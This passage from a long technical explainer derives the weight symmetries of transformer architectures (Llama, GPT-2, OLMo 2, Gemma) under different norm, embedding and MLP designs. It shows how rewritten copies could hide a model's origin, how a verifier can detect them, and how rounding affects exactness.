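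The optimiser's state imposes the same restriction. AdamW stores a running average of the squared gradient for each weight. Squaring removes signs, so a signed permutation only reorders these averages. Updating them for a dense rotation would require products of different weights' gradients, which AdamW doesn't store. He derived this from the algebra and did not test it by resuming training.

His relabeling tests on seven models, introduced in the first section, cover the changes that the theorem allows. He compared logits before and after each change on five short prompts, or on five random images for a vision model. Five of the models don't centre the stream, so he applied signed permutations to them. He applied only reorderings to the two LayerNorm models, BERT-base and ViT-B/16. The largest change in any logit was 1.28 × 10⁻⁴, in Llama-2-7B-chat.

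Reorderings also worked on GPT-2, but independent sign flips moved its logits by up to 105.8. In another control, he added bias vectors to two writers in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and relabelled everything except those biases. This moved the logits by 10.1, so an obfuscated copy breaks if its writer biases aren't relabelled too.

These tests don't show that signed permutations are the only option when the gains stay in place, because none of them tries a dense rotation. That claim rests on the proof, which needs every pair of coordinates to differ in at least one norm's gains. Sweeney checked this in the stored weights of five models, counting only exactly equal numbers as ties:

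| Model | Norms on the stream | Most coordinates sharing one gain in a single norm | Pairs equal in every norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33 | 345 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 33 | 308 | 0 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 65 | 124 | 0 |
| SmolLM2-360M-Instruct | 65 | 108 | 0 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 45 | 2 | 0 |

The models come from only three families, but the result is what one would expect of generic weights. The large groups of equal gains within single norms probably come from storing gains in a 16-bit format, which has few distinct values in any narrow range. These groups don't affect his theorem, but they can matter in a model with tied embeddings.

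### One matrix for input and output

Many models reuse the embedding matrix as the unembedding, which saves memory. These include GPT-2, Llama-3.2-1B, the smaller Qwen2.5 models and the Gemma models. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B store two separate matrices.

If E is the embedding matrix, with one column per token, a model with tied embeddings computes its logits as EᵀD n(x), where D holds the gains of the final norm. Rotating the stream turns E into UE, and tying forces the unembedding to become EᵀUᵀ. The new logits are EᵀUᵀD′U n(x). They equal the old ones for every x only if

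UᵀD′U = D,

because E has full rank in a generic model. This is the condition for keeping the gains in place, but now it comes from the file format and not from a wish to preserve coordinates. The unembedding can't absorb the gain because it has to stay equal to the embedding.

Some rotations change the logits in a way that no choice of final gains can undo. For example, a model with two tokens and a two-dimensional stream could have token embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1) and final gains (1, 2). The stream vector (1, 0) then gives logits of 1.414 and 0, and (0, 1) gives 0 and 2.828. Rotating the stream by 45 degrees turns the embeddings into (0.707, 0.707) and (−0.707, 0.707). Matching the first pair of logits now requires both gains to be 1, but matching the second requires both to be 2.

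If the final gains all differ, the only rotations still allowed are signed permutations. The copy's final gains are then the original gains in a different order, multiplied by a common factor if the obfuscator also rescales the whole residual stream.

The other norms don't restrict U, because the matrices that read their outputs can still absorb the gains. The rotations a tied model allows therefore depend only on ties in the final norm, and Sweeney's finding that no two coordinates have equal gains in every norm doesn't settle which ones are allowed. Sweeney doesn't report which norm of Llama-3.2-1B has the tie among 345 coordinates. If it is the final norm, those coordinates can rotate among themselves, which adds 345 × 344 / 2 = 59,340 degrees of freedom. A verifier who looks only for signed permutations would miss such a rotation.

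Yukhimchuk and colleagues use a single gain, which would remove the restriction because a multiple of the identity satisfies the equation for every U. In their scheme, the user keeps the embedding and unembedding and undoes the rotation before computing logits, so tied embeddings cause no difficulty.

### What tying does to GPT-2

The previous section showed that a LayerNorm model's output doesn't change when a component adds a multiple of the all-ones vector to the stream. GPT-2's token embeddings would therefore have 50,257 free numbers, one per token, if they weren't tied to the unembedding. With tying, adding c to every entry of a token's column also changes that token's logit by c times the sum of the final norm's outputs. When the final gains are unequal, this sum varies with the input, so no fixed correction can cancel the change. If all 50,257 columns receive the same c, every logit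 shifts by the same amount and the next-token probabilities stay the same. Tying therefore leaves one free number if only those probabilities matter, and none if the logits must also stay the same.

Tying also restricts GPT-2's rotations, as the following derivation shows. LayerNorm's output before the gain always has mean zero, so the condition on the final gains has to hold only for zero-mean vectors. It becomes UᵀD′U = D + c·11ᵀ for some c, where 1 is the all-ones vector. U must also preserve the all-ones direction, and together these conditions force c = 0. For generic final gains, the only remaining changes are therefore reordering the stream's coordinates and flipping all their signs together. Sweeney lists the same changes for LayerNorm, but here they are the only ones even if the weights that read the stream may absorb gains.

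### Untying the embeddings

An obfuscator can restore the rotations by storing a separate unembedding, EᵀDUᵀD′⁻¹. The Llama format allows this if the configuration declares that the embeddings are not tied, so the model still loads in standard software. But Llama-3.2-1B has 128,256 tokens and a width of 2,048, so the second matrix adds 262,668,288 numbers and makes the file about a fifth larger.

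Another derivation shows that a verifier can also detect the copy from its embedding and unembedding matrices. The transposed unembedding equals K times the copy's embedding, where K = D′⁻¹UDUᵀ is a single 2,048 × 2,048 matrix. The verifier can solve for K without the original model, using 262,668,288 equations for 4,194,304 unknowns. The equations hold up to rounding for the copy, whereas they would have a large misfit if the two matrices had been learned separately.

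The solution also gives the gains of the original model's final norm, which are the eigenvalues of D′K = UDUᵀ. Fine-tuning after the change would make this relation less exact, because training would update the two matrices independently.

### Norms on a sublayer's output

Llama normalises the input to each sublayer. OLMo 2 instead normalises each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream, and Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise both. The gain of an output norm is applied after the sublayer's last weight matrix, so no later matrix in the sublayer can absorb it.

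If a writer produces the vector y, the sublayer adds D n(y) to the stream. The values of n(y) lie on a sphere, which the gains stretch into an ellipsoid whose axes point along the coordinates of the stream. In two dimensions, gains of (1, 2) give an ellipse twice as tall as it is wide. Rotating the stream by 45 degrees would require tilting this ellipse, but gains can only produce ellipses aligned with the coordinate axes. If the gains all differ in size, U has to map each coordinate axis to a coordinate axis.

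The algebra is almost the same as for tied embeddings:

1. The new writer has to produce vectors whose length is a fixed multiple of the original length, since the norm divides by that length. It must therefore be a multiple of OW for some orthogonal matrix O.
2. The contribution has to rotate with the stream, so D′O = UD.
3. Multiplying each side by its own transpose removes O and leaves D′² = UD²Uᵀ.

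The gains appear squared because the writer matrix can absorb a sign but not a change of size. The same U must satisfy the equation for every output norm, so it can mix two coordinates only if their gains have equal size within each norm. Sweeney's census included no models of this kind, but two coordinates would be very unlikely to agree by chance in dozens of norms.

In OLMo 2, the sublayers read the stream directly, so their input weights could compensate for any invertible U, not only rotations. The final norm restricts U to orthogonal matrices, up to an overall scale, and the output norms restrict it further to signed permutations. OLMo 2 doesn't tie its embeddings, but that doesn't help an obfuscator here, because the restriction to signed permutations comes from the norms inside the layers.

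Output norms add a small extra freedom because they remove the length of each sublayer's output. We can multiply W_O and W_down independently by any positive constants without a matching change elsewhere. As with normalised queries, this is exact only in the textbook formula for RMSNorm.

The original transformer and BERT use an older design that adds the sublayer's output to the stream, then normalises the sum. The gain again acts on the stream itself, and the next skip connection carries the result onward, so the weights that read the stream next can't absorb the gain for the whole model. Sweeney proves that the relabellings he allows still work with this placement, and relabelling BERT-base changed its logits by at most 2.29 × 10⁻⁵.

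### Recognising a relabelled copy

If only signed permutations are possible, each row of the copy's embedding matrix equals a row of the original, possibly with its sign flipped. A verifier can then recover U by comparing rows. The comparison has to ignore the sign of the correlation, because a flipped row has a correlation of −1 with its match and a search for the highest correlation would miss it.

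Sweeney demonstrated the error by applying a known relabeling to stream activations from each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Matching by correlation recovered only 49.4% to 49.9% of the reordering. Matching by the absolute value of the correlation, then reading off the sign, recovered all of it. The activations came from 30 short texts, and 22 tokens were enough for TinyLlama.

Ordinary fine-tuning barely moves the coordinates, so they need no relabeling before a fine-tuned model is compared with its parent. Every residual-stream coordinate of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched the same-numbered coordinate of its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The match rate was 91.5% for the parent's closest sibling and 0.2% for Qwen2-1.5B, which came from an earlier training run. Lineage is therefore easy to identify from coordinate numbers, unless someone has scrambled them.

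For models that allow every rotation, a verifier has to fit a general orthogonal matrix U. Sweeney also measures how close U is to a signed permutation by finding the nearest one, P, and computing ρ = tr(UᵀP)/d, which is 1 if U is a signed permutation and smaller otherwise. A 45-degree rotation of two coordinates scores 0.707. The matrix fitted between the DeepSeek model and its parent scored 0.966, while the one fitted against Qwen2-1.5B scored 0.110, close to the chance level of 0.088.

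If two sets of weights match exactly after a rotation, a low ρ suggests that someone applied a dense rotation, since fine-tuning leaves the coordinates nearly in place. It doesn't prove that they meant to hide the model's origin, because compression methods such as QuaRot also rotate models.

### The residual group for each design

The table assumes generic weights whose gains differ in size, and it leaves out overall scales. Its count of free numbers includes only those in the rotation U, not the gains that the matrices reading the normalised output can absorb.

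| Where the norm sits | Embeddings | Allowed changes to the stream | Free numbers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm before each sublayer | separate | any orthogonal matrix | d(d − 1)/2 | Llama-2-7B |
| RMSNorm before each sublayer | tied | signed permutations, plus rotations among coordinates with equal final gains | 0 without ties | Llama-3.2-1B |
| RMSNorm with a single gain, before each sublayer | either | any orthogonal matrix | d(d − 1)/2 | Yukhimchuk and colleagues' modified Llama |
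| LayerNorm before each sublayer | separate | orthogonal matrices that send the all-ones vector to plus or minus itself | (d − 1)(d − 2)/2 | Pythia |
| LayerNorm before each sublayer | tied | reorderings and one flip of all signs | 0 | GPT-2 |
| RMSNorm on each sublayer's output | separate | signed permutations | 0 | OLMo 2 |
| RMSNorm before each sublayer and on its output | tied | signed permutations | 0 | Gemma 2, Gemma 3 |

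## What can change inside a ReLU, GELU or SwiGLU MLP?

Only the MLP itself uses its hidden layer, so an obfuscator can change that layer's coordinates without changing the rest of the model, as with the queries and values of a head. The activation function determines which of these changes leave the MLP's output the same. An obfuscator can reorder the neurons in every MLP that current language models use. A ReLU neuron also has one free scale, while a GELU neuron has none. A SwiGLU neuron has one, but between a different pair of weights than in a ReLU layer.

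### Why a rotation of the hidden layer fails

An ungated MLP computes W_down σ(W_up x), where the activation σ acts on each hidden coordinate separately. By the rule from the first section, W_down can undo a matrix A applied before σ only if a single matrix B satisfies σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every hidden vector z. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown et al., 2022) calls the set of all A for which such a B exists the activation's intertwiner group.

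In a two-neuron ReLU layer, no matrix B applied after the ReLU can reproduce the effect of rotating the hidden vector by 45 degrees before it. The rotation sends (1, 0) to (0.707, 0.707), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and (0, 1) to (−0.707, 0.707), which ReLU turns into (0, 0.707). These two results determine B, which must then send (1, 1) to (0.707, 1.414). But the rotation sends (1, 1) to (0, 1.414), which ReLU leaves unchanged.

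The same thing happens with any activation that isn't a straight line. Suppose a new neuron receives a₁z₁ + a₂z₂, with both coefficients nonzero, and some mixture of the old outputs reproduces its output:

σ(a₁z₁ + a₂z₂) = b₁σ(z₁) + b₂σ(z₂).

On the right side, the effect of changing z₁ doesn't depend on z₂, but on the left side it does unless σ is linear. Each new neuron can therefore depend on only one old neuron, so the only possible changes are reordering the neurons and scaling each one by a factor. Godfrey and colleagues derive the groups for several activations this way, including the ReLU group from the first section and the sigmoid group, which contains only reorderings. *Relative Representations* (2024) gives the same general form, a reordering times a diagonal matrix, for GELU.

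Godfrey and colleagues also tested the difference on small image classifiers with about 87% accuracy. They transformed one layer's weights, froze the network up to that layer, and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. A random rotation reduced accuracy much more than randomly reordering the neurons and rescaling them by positive factors, because the later layers could undo only the reordering and rescaling. In networks with ReLU, they found that single neurons are easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons, but not at layers where they had removed the activation.

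Bento and Seabra give two reasons why rotating the hidden layer of a gated MLP doesn't preserve its function. SiLU acts on each coordinate separately, and the two branches are multiplied coordinate by coordinate, so rotating both factors before multiplying them doesn't give the rotated product. Their quantisation method needs a rotated hidden layer, so it merges the reverse rotation into W_down and performs the forward rotation at run time. This adds 3.2% to 5.1% to the MLP's running time at the size of LLaMA-2 7B. An obfuscator could do the same only by shipping custom code.

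### Reordering the neurons

In an ungated MLP, a neuron consists of a row of W_up, its bias if it has one, and a column of W_down. In a gated MLP, it also has a row of W_gate. Reordering the neurons preserves the output if all of a neuron's parts move together, as with the two neurons in the first section. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) proves this for SwiGLU and notes that it also holds for GLU, GeGLU and ReGLU. Each MLP in LLaMA-2 7B has 11,008 neurons, so the number of ways to order them has 39,713 digits.

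Neurons can be reordered because the same activation function applies to each of them. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) studies networks designed to prevent this. They use the activation η(Fz) ⊙ z, where F is a fixed matrix and η acts on each coordinate separately, so each coordinate's gate depends on all the others through its own row of F. If the entries of F are all different, reordering the activation's inputs never simply reorders its outputs in the same way. Standard language models have no such matrix, so their neurons can still be reordered.

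### Rescaling a neuron

Scaling a neuron's input by c scales its output by a fixed factor b if σ(cz) = bσ(z) for every z. ReLU satisfies this for every positive c, with b = c, so the factor of 10 in the first section's example could have been any positive number. The neuron's bias is scaled by the same factor as its incoming weights. A negative c fails because it turns the neuron on for inputs that used to turn it off.

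SiLU and GELU allow no factor other than 1. Near zero, SiLU(z) is approximately z/2 + z²/4, so the condition becomes

cz/2 + c²z²/4 = bz/2 + bz²/4.

Scaling a GELU neuron's input by a nonzero factor c can be undone at its output only if GELU(cz) = b·GELU(z) for some constant b. Near zero, GELU(z) is approximately z/2 + 0.4z². Matching the terms in z requires b = c, and matching the terms in z² requires b = c², so c must be 1. The only exact symmetries of an ungated GELU layer, such as GPT-2's, are therefore reorderings of its hidden neurons. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* reaches the same conclusion.

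### What the second branch of SwiGLU adds

SwiGLU is now standard in open models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026). It multiplies SiLU(W_gate x) by W_up x, which passes through no activation. Multiplying a row of W_up by any nonzero c, positive or negative, and the matching column of W_down by 1/c therefore leaves the MLP's output unchanged. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) writes this rescaling as an invertible diagonal matrix between W_up and W_down, which applies in addition to reordering the hidden neurons.

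Suppose a neuron has gate input 1, up value 3 and down weight 2. SiLU(1) is 0.731, so the neuron contributes 0.731 × 3 × 2 = 4.386.

| Change | Gate input | Up value | Down weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4.386 |
| multiply up by −2, divide down by −2 | 1 | −6 | −1 | 4.386 |
| double the gate input, halve the down weight | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5.285 |

The last change is a symmetry of ReLU layers, and here it raises the contribution by 20%.

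The gate row can't be rescaled without changing what the neuron computes, because a factor c inside SiLU changes the shape of the curve as well as its height. Even after dividing by c, the neuron computes SiLU(cz)/c = z · sigmoid(cz) instead of the original z · sigmoid(z). With a large c, the curve is almost a ReLU. The standard format fixes the sigmoid's steepness at 1, but software that stored a separate steepness for each neuron could undo the change.

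How much this forbidden change alters the output depends on the gate input. Doubling a gate input of 10 and halving the down weight changes the contribution by less than 0.005%, because SiLU is nearly linear there. At a gate input of −1, the same change shrinks the contribution by more than half. So a small gate rescaling by an obfuscator would leave the output nearly unchanged only on neurons whose gate inputs rarely come near zero.

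*Same Function, Different Gradients* points out that if the up branch has a bias, it must also be multiplied by c, while the gate's bias and the output bias stay the same. Llama's MLPs have no biases. As with queries and keys, rescaling also affects later training, because the gradient of the up row is divided by c and the gradient of the down column is multiplied by c. Training often caps gradient size, so a rescaled copy can reach the cap at different steps than the original.

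The free scale can also help compress weights. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) looks for equivalent weights that take up less space on disk, and it lists reordering and rescaling for SwiGLU among the transformations it can use. In a toy example with two matrices, rescaling by powers of two reduced six distinct stored values to two.

### Other gates

Shazeer's gated layers differ only in the function applied to the gate branch, and that function alone determines how much of the gate row can change.

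In ReGLU, which uses ReLU, the gate row can take any positive factor a and the up row any nonzero factor c, if the down column takes 1/(ac). This gives two free factors per neuron, one more than SwiGLU. GeGLU uses GELU and the original GLU uses the sigmoid, and both activations are as rigid as SiLU. The sigmoid is 0.5 at zero, so scaling its input can't scale its output by any factor other than 1, and the gate row's factor must therefore be 1.

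A bilinear layer has no activation function, so a neuron's hidden value is the product of its gate and up values. The gate and up rows can each be scaled by any nonzero factor, and they can be swapped because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. These are the only possible changes for a single bilinear neuron, because a product of two linear functions factors in only one way, up to order and scale.

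Adding an activation to the gate breaks the symmetry that exchanges the two branches. *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (2026) shows that applying the activation to the product of the branches instead would preserve this symmetry, along with the freedom to scale the branches by reciprocal factors. In the usual gated MLP, an exchange would require σ(g)u = σ(u)g for all values of g and u, so σ(g)/g would have to be constant and σ would have to be linear. ReGLU doesn't meet this condition either, since a neuron with g = 1 and u = −3 produces −3, but exchanging its rows gives 0.

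The table shows how many free numbers a single neuron with generic weights has. Neurons can be reordered in every MLP listed. Here g and u are the gate and up values, and an ungated neuron has only u.

| MLP | Hidden value | Free numbers | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ungated ReLU | ReLU(u) | 1 | none |
| ungated GELU (GPT-2) or SiLU | GELU(u) or SiLU(u) | 0 | none |
| GLU | sigmoid(g) · u | 1 | flip the signs of up and down |
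| SwiGLU (Llama) | SiLU(g) · u | 1 | flip the signs of up and down |
| GeGLU (Gemma) | GELU(g) · u | 1 | flip the signs of up and down |
| ReGLU | ReLU(g) · u | 2 | flip the signs of up and down |
| SiLU after the product | SiLU(g · u) | 1 | flip the signs of gate and up; exchange them |
| bilinear | g · u | 2 | flip any two of the three signs; exchange gate and up |

Each SwiGLU neuron in LLaMA-2 7B has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights but only one free scale. These scales still matter to a verifier because together they can change every entry of W_up and W_down, which hold two-thirds of the MLP's weights.

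### Flipping the sign of a gate

A gate row can't change its length, but its sign needs a separate argument, because SiLU has a partial symmetry under sign changes. For every z,

SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z.

ReLU and GELU satisfy the same identity. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* traces the use of this identity to earlier work on ungated networks and applies it to gated ones.

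If an obfuscator flips the sign of the example neuron's gate row, the gate input becomes −1 and SiLU returns −0.269. The neuron's contribution falls from 4.386 to −1.614, a difference of exactly 6, which is the product of the original gate input, the up value and the down weight. In general, flipping a gate row subtracts w(g·x)(u·x) from the output, where w is the neuron's column of W_down and g and u are its gate and up rows before the flip. The subtracted term is a bilinear neuron. In an ungated GELU layer, flipping a neuron's incoming row subtracts a linear term instead.

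Flipping several gates at once leaves the output unchanged if the remainders add up to zero for every input, which requires special weights. For instance, suppose two neurons have swapped rows and opposite down weights, (g, u, w) and (u, g, −w). If g·x = 1, u·x = 3 and w = 1, the two contribute 2.193 − 2.858 = −0.665. Flipping both gates gives −0.807 + 0.142 = −0.665 again, because the remainders, 3 and −3, cancel. Generic weights allow no such flips.

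*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* also shows where a gate's sign affects the layer's output. Half the difference between the outputs at x and −x doesn't depend on the signs of the gates, but half the sum of those outputs does. The function the layer computes therefore determines each gate's sign, so the sign isn't an arbitrary choice in the stored weights.

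### Is the list complete?

The argument against mixing neurons assumed that the hidden vector could take any value. In LLaMA-2 7B, the MLP computes 11,008 hidden values from only 4,096 inputs, so most hidden vectors never occur. In principle, some other change to the weights could preserve the output for those that do. Identifiability theorems address this possibility by establishing how far a network's function determines its weights.

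Zhao and colleagues survey these theorems, including the tanh result from the first section and one for ReLU networks with a single hidden layer. In those ReLU networks, the function determines the weights up to reordering neurons and rescaling them by positive factors, unless two neurons switch on and off along the same boundary. In deeper ReLU networks, some sets of weights have only the known symmetries, but others have hidden ones. Experiments suggest that the hidden ones become rarer as width increases and more common as depth increases.

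A simple derivation shows that normalisation can give ReLU layers a hidden symmetry. A normalised input has bounded length, so a neuron with a sufficiently negative bias never turns on, and its outgoing weights can take any values without changing the layer's output. Small changes to the weights leave the neuron off, so assuming generic weights doesn't rule out this symmetry. SiLU and GELU neurons don't have it because their output is never exactly zero over a whole range of inputs.

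The survey's general theorems don't apply to GELU or SiLU. One covers activations that level off at both ends, which these don't. Another requires no curvature at zero, where both functions curve. The survey also lists no theorem for gated layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction* notes that earlier work on ungated GELU and SiLU networks does not address the product of two branches, and it presents its own results as empirical. From the inputs and outputs of isolated layers of Qwen3-0.6B, computed in high precision, it recovered every gate sign correctly and gate lengths to within 0.2%, so its search did not find a different set of gates that computed the same function.

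For a single SwiGLU layer without biases, a proof is possible, though it is a derivation rather than a published theorem. It allows complex inputs and assumes that no two gate rows are multiples of each other and that no up row or down column is zero.

1. The sigmoid is 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which becomes infinite where e^(−z) = −1, at z = ±πi, ±3πi and so on. Each neuron therefore blows up on its own set of inputs, where g·x takes one of these values. Different neurons blow up in different places, so they can't cancel each other there. Two layers that compute the same function must blow up in the same places, and this fixes every gate row except for its sign.
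2. Near such a place, the size of the output is proportional to w(u·x). This fixes the product of the down column and the up row, so the two can differ from the original only by a factor c and its inverse.
3. Only the gate signs are left. Flipping some of them changes the output by the sum of their bilinear remainders, which isn't zero for generic weights.

So reordering the hidden units and rescaling between the up- and down-projections are the only changes that preserve such a layer's function. The argument still works if all inputs have the same length, as they do after RMSNorm. But it assumes that the layer can receive every vector of that length, whereas a real model's tokens produce only some of them, and it doesn't rule out changes in which several layers compensate for each other. It also relies on the sigmoid's poles in the complex plane, which the exact GELU doesn't have, so it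 doesn't cover GeGLU.

### Neurons that share a gate

Neurons with the same incoming weights have extra symmetries, as the first section's example shows and Zhang and Goldstein also note. In a SwiGLU layer, the neurons only need to share a gate row. If k neurons share the gate row g, their joint contribution is SiLU(g·x)DUx, where the columns of D are their down columns and the rows of U are their up rows. Replacing D with DA⁻¹ and U with AU leaves this contribution unchanged for any invertible k-by-k matrix A, which gives k² free parameters instead of k.

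An obfuscator can create such duplicates by splitting one neuron into two with the same gate row and down column, as long as their up rows sum to the original. Each up-row entry of 3 in the example could become 10 and −7. The obfuscated copy of the model then has a wider hidden layer, which the configuration file can declare, and neither up row resembles the original. However, the repeated gate rows make the split easy to detect, and adding the matching up rows reverses it.

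ReLU layers also allow a split that divides a neuron's incoming weights. Since ReLU(z) = ReLU(0.3z) + ReLU(0.7z), one neuron can become two with 30% and 70% of its incoming weights and the same outgoing weights. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* calls the resulting changes semi-permutations. SiLU gates don't allow this split, for the same reason that they don't allow rescaling.

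### Matching neurons between two files

The rigid gate makes it easy to match the neurons of two SwiGLU layers. Once a verifier has undone any change to the stream's coordinates and multiplied the normalisation gains into the weights that read from the stream, every gate row of an exact copy equals one gate row of the original. An obfuscator therefore cannot change the lengths of the gate rows by anything it does inside the MLP. For each matched neuron, the up row must be c times the original, with the same c for all 4,096 entries, and the down column must be the original divided by c.

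Horoi and colleagues match neurons by finding the single reordering that maximises the total similarity of the gate rows, up rows and down columns, without allowing for rescaling. This suits their two closely related, unobfuscated models, but a deliberate rescaling would defeat it. If an obfuscator flips the signs of a neuron's up row and down column, those two parts lower the correct match's score. For a neuron whose three parts have equal length, the correct match scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, while an unrelated neuron scores about 0. Using only the gate rows avoids this problem.

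Ungated GELU layers are even simpler to check, because an exact copy has the same incoming rows and outgoing columns in a different order. In a ReLU layer, a verifier first has to scale each incoming row to unit length and multiply the matching outgoing column by the row's original length. The same step works for the up rows and down columns of a SwiGLU layer, but it doesn't determine their signs, because negating an up row and its down column together leaves the output unchanged.

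## How much freedom does a whole model have, and how exactly does it hold on stored weights?

An obfuscator can move the weights of Llama-3.1-8B in 13,338,624 independent directions without changing the model's output. For the smallest GPT-2, the figure is 1,346,584. Both totals are derived by adding up the counts for individual components, and they assume exact arithmetic. With stored weights, how closely a rewritten file reproduces the original's output depends on the change made to the weights and on the number format.

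### Adding up Llama-3.1-8B

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, and separate embedding and unembedding matrices. Each layer has 8 groups of query heads with 128 coordinates per head, and a SwiGLU MLP with 14,336 neurons. An RMSNorm precedes each of the 64 sublayers, and one more precedes the unembedding.

| Change | Calculation | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| rotations of the residual stream | 4,096 × 4,095 / 2 | 8,386,560 |
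| values and output (B) | 32 × 8 × 128² | 4,194,304 |
| up and down scales of the MLP neurons | 32 × 14,336 | 458,752 |
| normalisation gains | 65 × 4,096 | 266,240 |
| queries and keys (A) | 32 × 8 × 128 | 32,768 |
| total | | 13,338,624 |

The model has 8,030,261,248 weights, so about 0.17% of its dimensions are redundant. Stream rotations account for 63% of these redundant dimensions and value changes for another 31%. Queries and keys contribute only 0.25% because of RoPE. Without it, they would have 4,194,304 free numbers, as many as the values.

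Adding the counts is correct only if the five kinds of change don't overlap. Suppose a combination of all five leaves every weight in the file unchanged. Only a stream rotation changes the embedding matrix, which has full rank, so the rotation must be the identity. The stored gains are also unchanged, so the gain changes must be trivial. With the stream and gains fixed, W_K can change only through A, W_V only through B, and W_up only through the neurons' scales, so these changes must be trivial too. Different settings of the 13,338,624 numbers therefore always give different files.

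The total is a lower bound on the model's freedom, because the completeness proofs cover only single layers. It also omits the scale of the whole stream, which is free only in the textbook formula for RMSNorm. If only the next-token probabilities must stay the same, the model has 4,096 more free numbers, because adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding shifts all the logits equally.

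An obfuscator can also reorder the neurons and heads within each layer. The neurons of one layer have 14,336! possible orders, a number with 53,363 digits, and the heads have about 4.4 × 10¹⁵. Over 32 layers, the number of combined orders has about 1.7 million digits, so writing down one choice takes about 0.7 megabytes. Reorderings of the stream's coordinates don't add to this, because they are already among the rotations. Likewise, reorderings of the values inside a head are already among the choices of B.

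### Adding up GPT-2

The smallest GPT-2 has a stream with 768 coordinates and 12 layers, each with 12 heads of 64 coordinates and 3,072 GELU neurons. It uses LayerNorm, learned position vectors and tied embeddings.

Its 144 attention heads have the 1,179,648 free numbers computed earlier, split equally between A and B. The neurons have no free scales, because GELU allows none. The stream has no continuous rotations as long as the embeddings stay tied. The rest of the freedom comes from three smaller sources:

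- The key and value biases add 128 numbers per head, or 18,432.
- Each of the 24 norms before a sublayer has 768 gains and 768 biases that the following matrices can absorb, which makes 36,864. The final norm has none, because the tied unembedding can't absorb them.
- LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so writers and readers can shift along the direction it ignores. This adds 47,128 numbers for the writers, including the position vectors, and 64,512 for the readers.

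The total of 1,346,584 is 1.08% of the model's 124,439,808 weights.

The position vectors allow one more change if only the next-token probabilities have to stay the same. Adding a vector v to every token's embedding and subtracting v from every position vector leaves the residual stream unchanged. Because the embeddings are tied, v also enters the unembedding, where it shifts all the logits for a given input by the same amount. This doesn't change the probabilities, so it adds 768 free numbers. A RoPE model has no position vectors, so it lacks this freedom.

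GPT-2 also has more kinds of separate reorderings. Each layer's neurons can be ordered in 3,072! ways and its heads in 12! ways. The residual stream's coordinates can be ordered in 768! ways, and these reorderings count separately because GPT-2 has no continuous rotations that contain them.

### Which model is freer?

Which model has more freedom depends on the component. Llama-3.1-8B has about 65 times as many weights as GPT-2, but GPT-2 has 18 times as many free numbers in its queries and keys. Llama has millions of free numbers from rotating the residual stream and hundreds of thousands from rescaling MLP neurons, while GPT-2 has neither kind. As a share of all weights, GPT-2 has about six times as many free numbers as Llama.

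These two models differ in too many ways to show what each design choice does. A clearer comparison changes one component of Llama-3.1-8B at a time and keeps all the sizes the same.

| Version | Free numbers |
|---|---|
| as released | 13,338,624 |
| without RoPE | 17,500,160 |
| LayerNorm with gains but no biases | 15,294,977 |
| ungated GELU MLP | 12,879,872 |
| tied embeddings | 4,947,968 |

Tying the embeddings removes more freedom than any of the other changes because it removes all the rotations. LayerNorm increases the total freedom, even though it blocks nearly every randomly chosen rotation. It removes 4,095 dimensions of rotation but adds one free number for each column of every writer and each row of every reader, or 1,960,448 in all.

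Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, calculates what fraction of the weights is redundant in attention alone. For plain attention with H heads that split the stream's width between them, the fraction is 1/(2H), or 1/24 (4.2%) for the smallest GPT-2. In Llama-3.1-8B, where query heads share keys and RoPE restricts A, it is 0.31%. Morrow suggests that designs such as multiple heads, RoPE and shared keys may work better partly because more of their weights have an effect, which would confound other explanations of their success.

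The effect is probably small. Cutting redundancy from 4.2% to 0.3% gives the attention layers about 4% more useful weights, and attention holds only a sixth of Llama's weights. Morrow also points out that exact redundancy falls far short of explaining why people can prune most of a network's weights. Pruning experiments suggest that 10% to 20% of the weights matter, while the symmetry count leaves about 90% or more as non-redundant.

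### What rounding does to a symmetry

Meta released Llama-3.1-8B in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps 8 significant binary digits. Rounding to this format changes a weight by up to 0.39%. The other common 16-bit format, float16, keeps 11 digits and rounds to within 0.05%. 32-bit floats round to within 0.000006%.

A few changes need no rounding. Reordering weights and flipping their signs keep every digit, and so does a quarter turn of a rotary plane, which combines the two. Multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent, so it is also exact unless the result is too large or too small for the format.

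Other factors do cause errors. Suppose a neuron has an up weight of 1.0078125 and a down weight of 1, both of which bfloat16 can store exactly. Doubling the first and halving the second gives 2.015625 and 0.5, whose product is still 1.0078125. Multiplying the first by 3 and dividing the second by 3 gives 3.0234375 and 1/3, which bfloat16 rounds to 3.03125 and 0.333984375. The product of the rounded weights is 1.0124, which is 0.45% too large.

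An error of this size is usually harmless. Developers generally train with more precise weights and round them once for release, so a rewritten bfloat16 copy differs from the released file about as much as the released file differs from the trained weights.

Rounding during addition can also change the output, even when every stored weight is intact. In bfloat16, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) − 256 gives 0, while (256 − 256) + 1 gives 1. Hardware usually adds in higher precision and rounds at the end, which makes the differences much smaller, but the order of the terms still matters. Reordering an MLP's neurons can therefore change the output, because it changes the order in which multiplication by W_down adds their contributions.

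### How many tokens change

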